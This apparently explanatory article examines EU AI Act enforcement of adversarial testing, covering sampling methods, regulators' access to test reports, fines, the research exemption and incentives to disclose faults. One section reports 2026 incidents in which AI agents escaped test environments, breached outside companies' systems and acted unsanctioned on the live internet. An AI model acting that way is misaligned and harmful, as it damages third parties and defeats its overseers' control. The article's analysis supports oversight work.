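OpenAI evaluated its own method here, but an authority can check a forecast of this kind. If a provider predicts two failures per 100,000 conversations and the real number is 35, the authority can ask why. Outsiders would find it harder to make the forecast because they lack the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

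### What adversarial search adds

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

Stratified sampling, a suggested remedy, draws more cases from the areas where failures are likely and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns dangerous chemicals, and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those. A random sample of 1 million conversations would contain about 100 such conversations and probably no failures among them. If testers collected 10,000 conversations about chemicals, they would expect about ten failures. They could then divide the failure rate by 10,000 to get the rate of chemical-related failures across all conversations. This works only if testers know where failures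 are likely, and it cannot cover a new product feature that no past conversation has used.

Nessler and colleagues accept that random tests do not predict how a system will stand up to deliberate attackers, who do not choose their inputs at random. They point out that chatbot users behave rather like attackers, because those who dislike an answer reword the question until they get a better one.

Random and adaptive tests can differ greatly in how likely they are to find a fault. Suppose a dishonest broker can word an application in 15,625 ways, and only three of them get a bad loan approved. The failure rate across all wordings is about 0.02 per cent, and a random sample of 520 has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. An adaptive tester who can see the model's estimates might find one after about 25 submissions. A broker who found one would use it for every client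 and perhaps sell it to other brokers. The share of applications that exploit the fault would then depend on how fast the wording spread, which the provider could not have estimated from any sample of past applications.

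## What authorities do with test results

If a tester finds one of the three wordings that get a bad loan approved, the tester records it and the provider adds it to the signed test reports in its technical file. The provider does not have to send the file to anyone. Because the provider approves its own system, it can sell the loan model before any authority has read the reports.

National authorities cannot enforce the testing duties for the loan model until December 2027, when the high-risk requirements begin. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so the first disputes about testing concern those models.

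### Who can see the loan model's test reports

Under *Article 74*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the financial supervisor normally oversees high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services, though a country may choose another authority. The supervisor has full access to the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the model, as far as its work requires. It could use this access to rescore a test with its own definition of a good borrower.

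The supervisor can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and has either exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. For the loan model, the code may matter less than the trained parameters, the numbers that turn an applicant's details into a score. Article 74 does not mention them. The supervisor can still learn a lot by sending the system test applications. The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity, and Article 74 allows them to do this remotely. A supervisor posing as a small bank would get the version ordinary customers get.

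*Article 77*, also in the Future of Life Institute's edition, gives bodies that protect fundamental rights a separate way to get information. If an equality body suspects that the model treats people returning from parental leave unfairly, it can get the information it needs from the supervisor, who must ask the provider or the bank for it where necessary. Before the July 2026 amendment, the equality body could request documentation directly. The change spares providers duplicate requests, but the equality body now depends on how quickly the supervisor acts.

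If the documents do not settle the matter, the equality body can make a reasoned request for a test. The supervisor must then organise one within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body. The equality body might ask for a test using pairs of applications that differ only in a year of parental leave, which the provider may never have tried. Rejected applicants cannot order such a test themselves. Both authorities must keep the provider's documents confidential.

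### How the AI Office can test a general-purpose model

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a provider's records of adversarial testing and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may evaluate the model under *Article 92* after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

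The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand every kind of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's trained parameters and the ability to change its internal state during a test. It can also set a minimum connection speed. At one reply a minute, an automated test that needs 100,000 replies would take more than two months. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the testers' work so that the provider can't see their questions.

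The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. To judge their independence, it considers shared owners, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably realistic because a strict ban could exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto.

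### From a bad result to a penalty

A failed test does not in itself break the law. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Commission to fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" infringes its duties, refuses a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to comply with a requested measure, or denies access for an evaluation. Finding a dangerous weakness and repairing it before release is not one of these grounds for a fine.

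The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

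Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can also request measures:

- It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and legal representatives.
- It can ask for risk mitigation if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.
- It can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

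The Commission's power to request compliance measures does not cover Article 55, which requires adversarial testing. The Commission can fine a developer that skips this testing, but it can request mitigation only after it runs its own evaluation and finds a serious concern. This makes the AI Office's ability to run good tests more important.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of an infringement. In ordinary proceedings, the provider receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can also see the Commission's file, but normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents.

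National authorities can require the provider of the loan model to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and they can fine it. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide from a compliance company, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million for breaches of most provider duties, and 1 per cent or €7.5 million for misleading an authority. For small companies and start-ups, the lower figure in each pair applies. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million would therefore risk up to €120,000 for inadequate testing, but only €40,000 for hiding a bad result. A provider that cared only about fines might prefer to hide the result. For general-purpose models, the maximum is the same for both offences, which is a better arrangement.

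### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

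The Commission asked companies how they protect their models, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. It also asked about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. It has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. An employee who knows that a manager stopped a test early could now tell the AI Office directly, even if the office has not sent the company a formal request.

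The AI Office's resources are still modest. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The Next Web reported that the office and its external evaluators had struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now fine a provider that refuses access, but it still needs people who can make good use of that access.

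### When tests reached outside systems

In 2026, several AI agents broke into or interfered with other organisations' systems during tests. Developers test hacking skills to learn whether a model could help criminals, and a realistic test can give an agent the tools to do real damage. Regulators therefore began to ask how companies run their tests, as well as what they find.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, and said the model had treated them as within the scope of the exercise.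 Agents also took unsanctioned action on the live internet during a British government test in July, according to the report Willison quoted.

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

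Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they affected organisations in the EU.

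Formal proceedings could end in fines, but taking a model off the market would do little if the company had never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers could also say they had shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit suggested restricting models' internet access until the provider solves the safety problem. That would address the cause more directly but make some tests less realistic.

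### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

The AI Act may not apply to these tests. Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts "research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. On a plain reading, that includes tests of an unreleased model, even if a test goes badly wrong. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

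The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

There are two other ways around the exemption:

- **Internal use.** Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. This could cover a model that engineers already use in their daily work, but it is less convincing for one that runs only in a test environment.
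- **Real-world testing.** Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses this term for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, such as a trial of the loan model at one branch. An agent's unplanned escape does not fit that description well, though a developer that deliberately connected an agent to the live internet would have a weaker defence.

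Whether the exemption applies may depend on which model was tested. It covers tests done before a model reaches the market, so it does not seem to apply if the company had already released the model.

The Commission's purpose in covering unreleased models is easier to defend than its reading of the text. Article 55 requires developers to document adversarial testing, much of which they do before release, and this duty would mean little if the Commission could never examine what happened during those tests. But the Commission could examine the records after the model's release even if it had no authority over the test at the time. Under that interpretation, it could fine a developer for releasing a model after a poor risk assessment, but not for an escape by a model that never reached the market. The EU's courts may eventually have to decide.

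Even exempt research must comply with other EU law. Gori pointed to the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. If an AI agent escaped, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the company did not want this to happen, or whether to examine what the company did to prevent it. If the court examined prevention, the company's test plans and containment checks would become evidence.

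### The cost of looking for failures

A provider that tests thoroughly creates a record that others can use against it. Suppose two companies sell loan models with the same fault. One finds it and reports it to the supervisor, who opens an inquiry. The other runs an easy test, finds nothing and files a clean report. Unless someone else discovers the fault, the careless company avoids an inquiry.

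OpenAI and Anthropic now face possible investigations over 2026 breaches that they disclosed themselves. Failing to report an incident also carried a risk. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

A simple calculation shows when testing pays. Suppose the loan model is already on sale, and a thorough test would cost C and would certainly find any serious fault. Let g be the chance that the model has such a fault, R the cost of repairing it, and D the cost of disclosing it, including fines and lost customers. If the provider does not test, there is a chance p that someone else will discover an existing fault, which would then cost the provider H in total. On average, testing costs C + g(R + D)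 and not testing costs g × p × H. Testing is therefore cheaper when:

p > (C/g + R + D) / H

Suppose the test costs €50,000, the chance of a fault is one half, the repair costs €200,000, disclosure costs €500,000, and discovery by someone else costs €2 million. Testing then pays only if the chance of outside discovery is above 40 per cent. The remedies that people propose work on different parts of the formula:

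| Change (illustrative) | Chance of outside discovery above which testing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The law requires a test, and a thorough one costs no more than an easy one | 35% |
| Protection for honest disclosure reduces its cost to €100,000 | 20% |
| Higher penalties double the cost of a fault that others discover | 20% |

Mandatory tests have the smallest effect here, because the provider fears the result more than the price of the test. They stop a provider from avoiding tests altogether, but it can still choose gentle conditions, inexperienced testers or a short deadline. A rule that sets a minimum testing effort would help more than one that only requires a test.

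Protecting companies that disclose faults in good faith reduces the penalty they face for reporting them. But a company might report a fault and then keep selling the product without fixing it. Protection should therefore reduce the fine but not remove the duty to repair the fault or compensate people it harmed. It should also depend on a prompt and complete report. Article 99 of the AI Act already partly does this by requiring national authorities to consider, when setting a fine, whether the company reported the infringement itself. However, a provider cannot know in advance how much reporting will reduce its fine.

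Others would rather penalize carelessness more heavily. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on the Act, told Soares that Europe needs clearer rules and dissuasive fines "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility". In the example, doubling the cost of a fault that others discover has the same effect as protecting disclosure. But higher fines for every recorded failure would also make disclosure more expensive, which could cancel the benefit. Authorities should reserve the heaviest fines for companies that ignored a known fault or failed to look for an obvious one.

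Independent testers make it more likely that outsiders will discover a flaw, which gives developers less reason to avoid looking for it themselves. If that chance rose from 10 to 45 per cent, testing would pay in the original example even if fines stayed the same. The AI Office's planned work on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's, could help.

For its January workshop, the European Commission has asked whether embedded evaluators should also see incident records and logs of how a company uses its models internally, and be told about new training methods. An evaluator with that access might learn of an escape before the company decides whether to disclose it. The Commission has also asked how evaluators could widen their work once it has begun. That would matter if someone hired to study biological risks found a serious security fault.

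### How to read a test report

Officials can reward careful testing only if they can recognise it. Suppose the provider of the loan model reports that testers posing as dishonest brokers succeeded 12 times, that it fixed all 12 weaknesses and a retest found no more, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A rival whose model has the same faults reports no successful attacks, but its testers made only 25 attempts, while the provider's made 400. The rival's report looks better to an official who doesn't know how many attempts each made.

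The provider's testers succeeded in 3 per cent of their attempts. If the rival's model is equally weak and the attempts are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that 25 attempts will all fail (0.97²⁵). The report must therefore include the failed attempts.

The retest needs the same scrutiny. Before the repairs, 3 per cent of attacks succeeded. At that rate, a retest of 60 new attacks would have a 16 per cent chance of a clean result even if the repairs had achieved nothing. By the rule of three, a clean result would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 5 per cent, which is higher than the rate observed before the repairs. The official could reasonably ask for about 100 new attacks, because an unrepaired model would have less than a 5 per cent chance of resisting them all.

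The official also needs the test plan, with its date and any later changes. If the plan lists all four attackers from the threat model but the report covers only the broker, the provider may have run out of time, or it may have left out a test that went badly. The official should ask who dropped the other tests, when and why, and whether anyone had seen results by then.

Some omissions come from limits on the tester. For example, an outside team may have asked for the model's probability estimates and received only its decisions. The Commission's questions for the January workshop include how evaluators should report access that a company refused, and whether they should say if redactions affect their conclusions. National supervisors could ask for the same information. Redacting an employee's name probably changes nothing, but redacting the number of attempts makes the success rate impossible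 to check.

A margin of error covers only part of the uncertainty in a test result. In the recession test, the provider measured how the model scored applicants but partly assumed which of them would have repaid. The official should see how the result changes under a different assumption. If the model passes when 80 per cent of the affected borrowers would have repaid but fails at 85 per cent, the choice between those figures matters more than a more precise error rate.

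Finally, the provider has to explain why it accepted the residual risk, not just call it acceptable. A useful explanation would state how many good borrowers the model is likely to refuse, which safer options the provider rejected, what they would have cost, and who made the decision. For example, the provider might have decided against sending every application with an interrupted income to a loan officer because that would cost the bank €300,000 a year. If the supervisor thinks the bank should pay this, it can order a change and give a reason that the provider can respond to.
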